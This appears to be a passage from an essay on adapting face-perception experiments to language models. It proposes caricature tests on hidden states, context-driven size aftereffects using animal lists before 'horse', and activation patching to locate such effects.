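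Caricature experiments are harder to adapt to language models. The formula for caricaturing a face also works on hidden states, so an experimenter could exaggerate the difference between "elephant" and the average mammal by 50 per cent. But the model scores possible next words using weighted sums of the final hidden state, so exaggerating what is distinctive about an elephant would tend to raise the score for "elephant" whether or not the average has a special role. The evidence for norm-based coding would be stronger if moving the hidden state away from the average raised this score more than moving it the same distance away from its nearest neighbours.

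### Aftereffects

A language model's units don't become less responsive with use, and its weights don't change while it processes text, so it has no direct equivalent of neural adaptation. But earlier words can affect later hidden states through attention. After a list of elephants, hippos and rhinos, a model might represent a horse as smaller than it otherwise would, just as people see the average face differently after looking at an anti-face.

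The list of large animals could also have the opposite effect and make the horse seem larger. In the closest evidence, Shu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 usually followed the sizes stated in a prompt even when they were wrong. This shows that context can override what a model has learned about size, but not that reading about one object changes the represented size of another.

To test for an aftereffect, an experimenter could put lists of large, small or mixed animals before the word "horse" and measure the model's activation along the size direction at that word. The experimenter should also ask the model how tall the horse is in centimetres and whether it is big or small. If only the second answer changes, the list has probably changed what counts as "big" rather than the represented size of the horse. The lists should contain no numbers, because the model might copy them.

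The same method could distinguish a shifting norm from local repulsion, the two explanations of aftereffects in people. Suppose the list contains animals about as heavy as a horse, which is above the average for mammals. If the norm shifts towards them, both a sheep and an elephant should seem smaller, whereas local repulsion should make the sheep seem smaller and the elephant larger.

Even a clear aftereffect in a model could have a different cause from the aftereffect in people. Writers who have just described elephants may call a horse small, and a model trained to predict text could learn to do the same. Activation patching would help locate the effect. If copying the hidden state at "horse" from the elephant prompt into a neutral prompt shifts the answer in the same way, the context has altered the representation of the horse. If not, the change probably arises later, when the model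 selects its answer.
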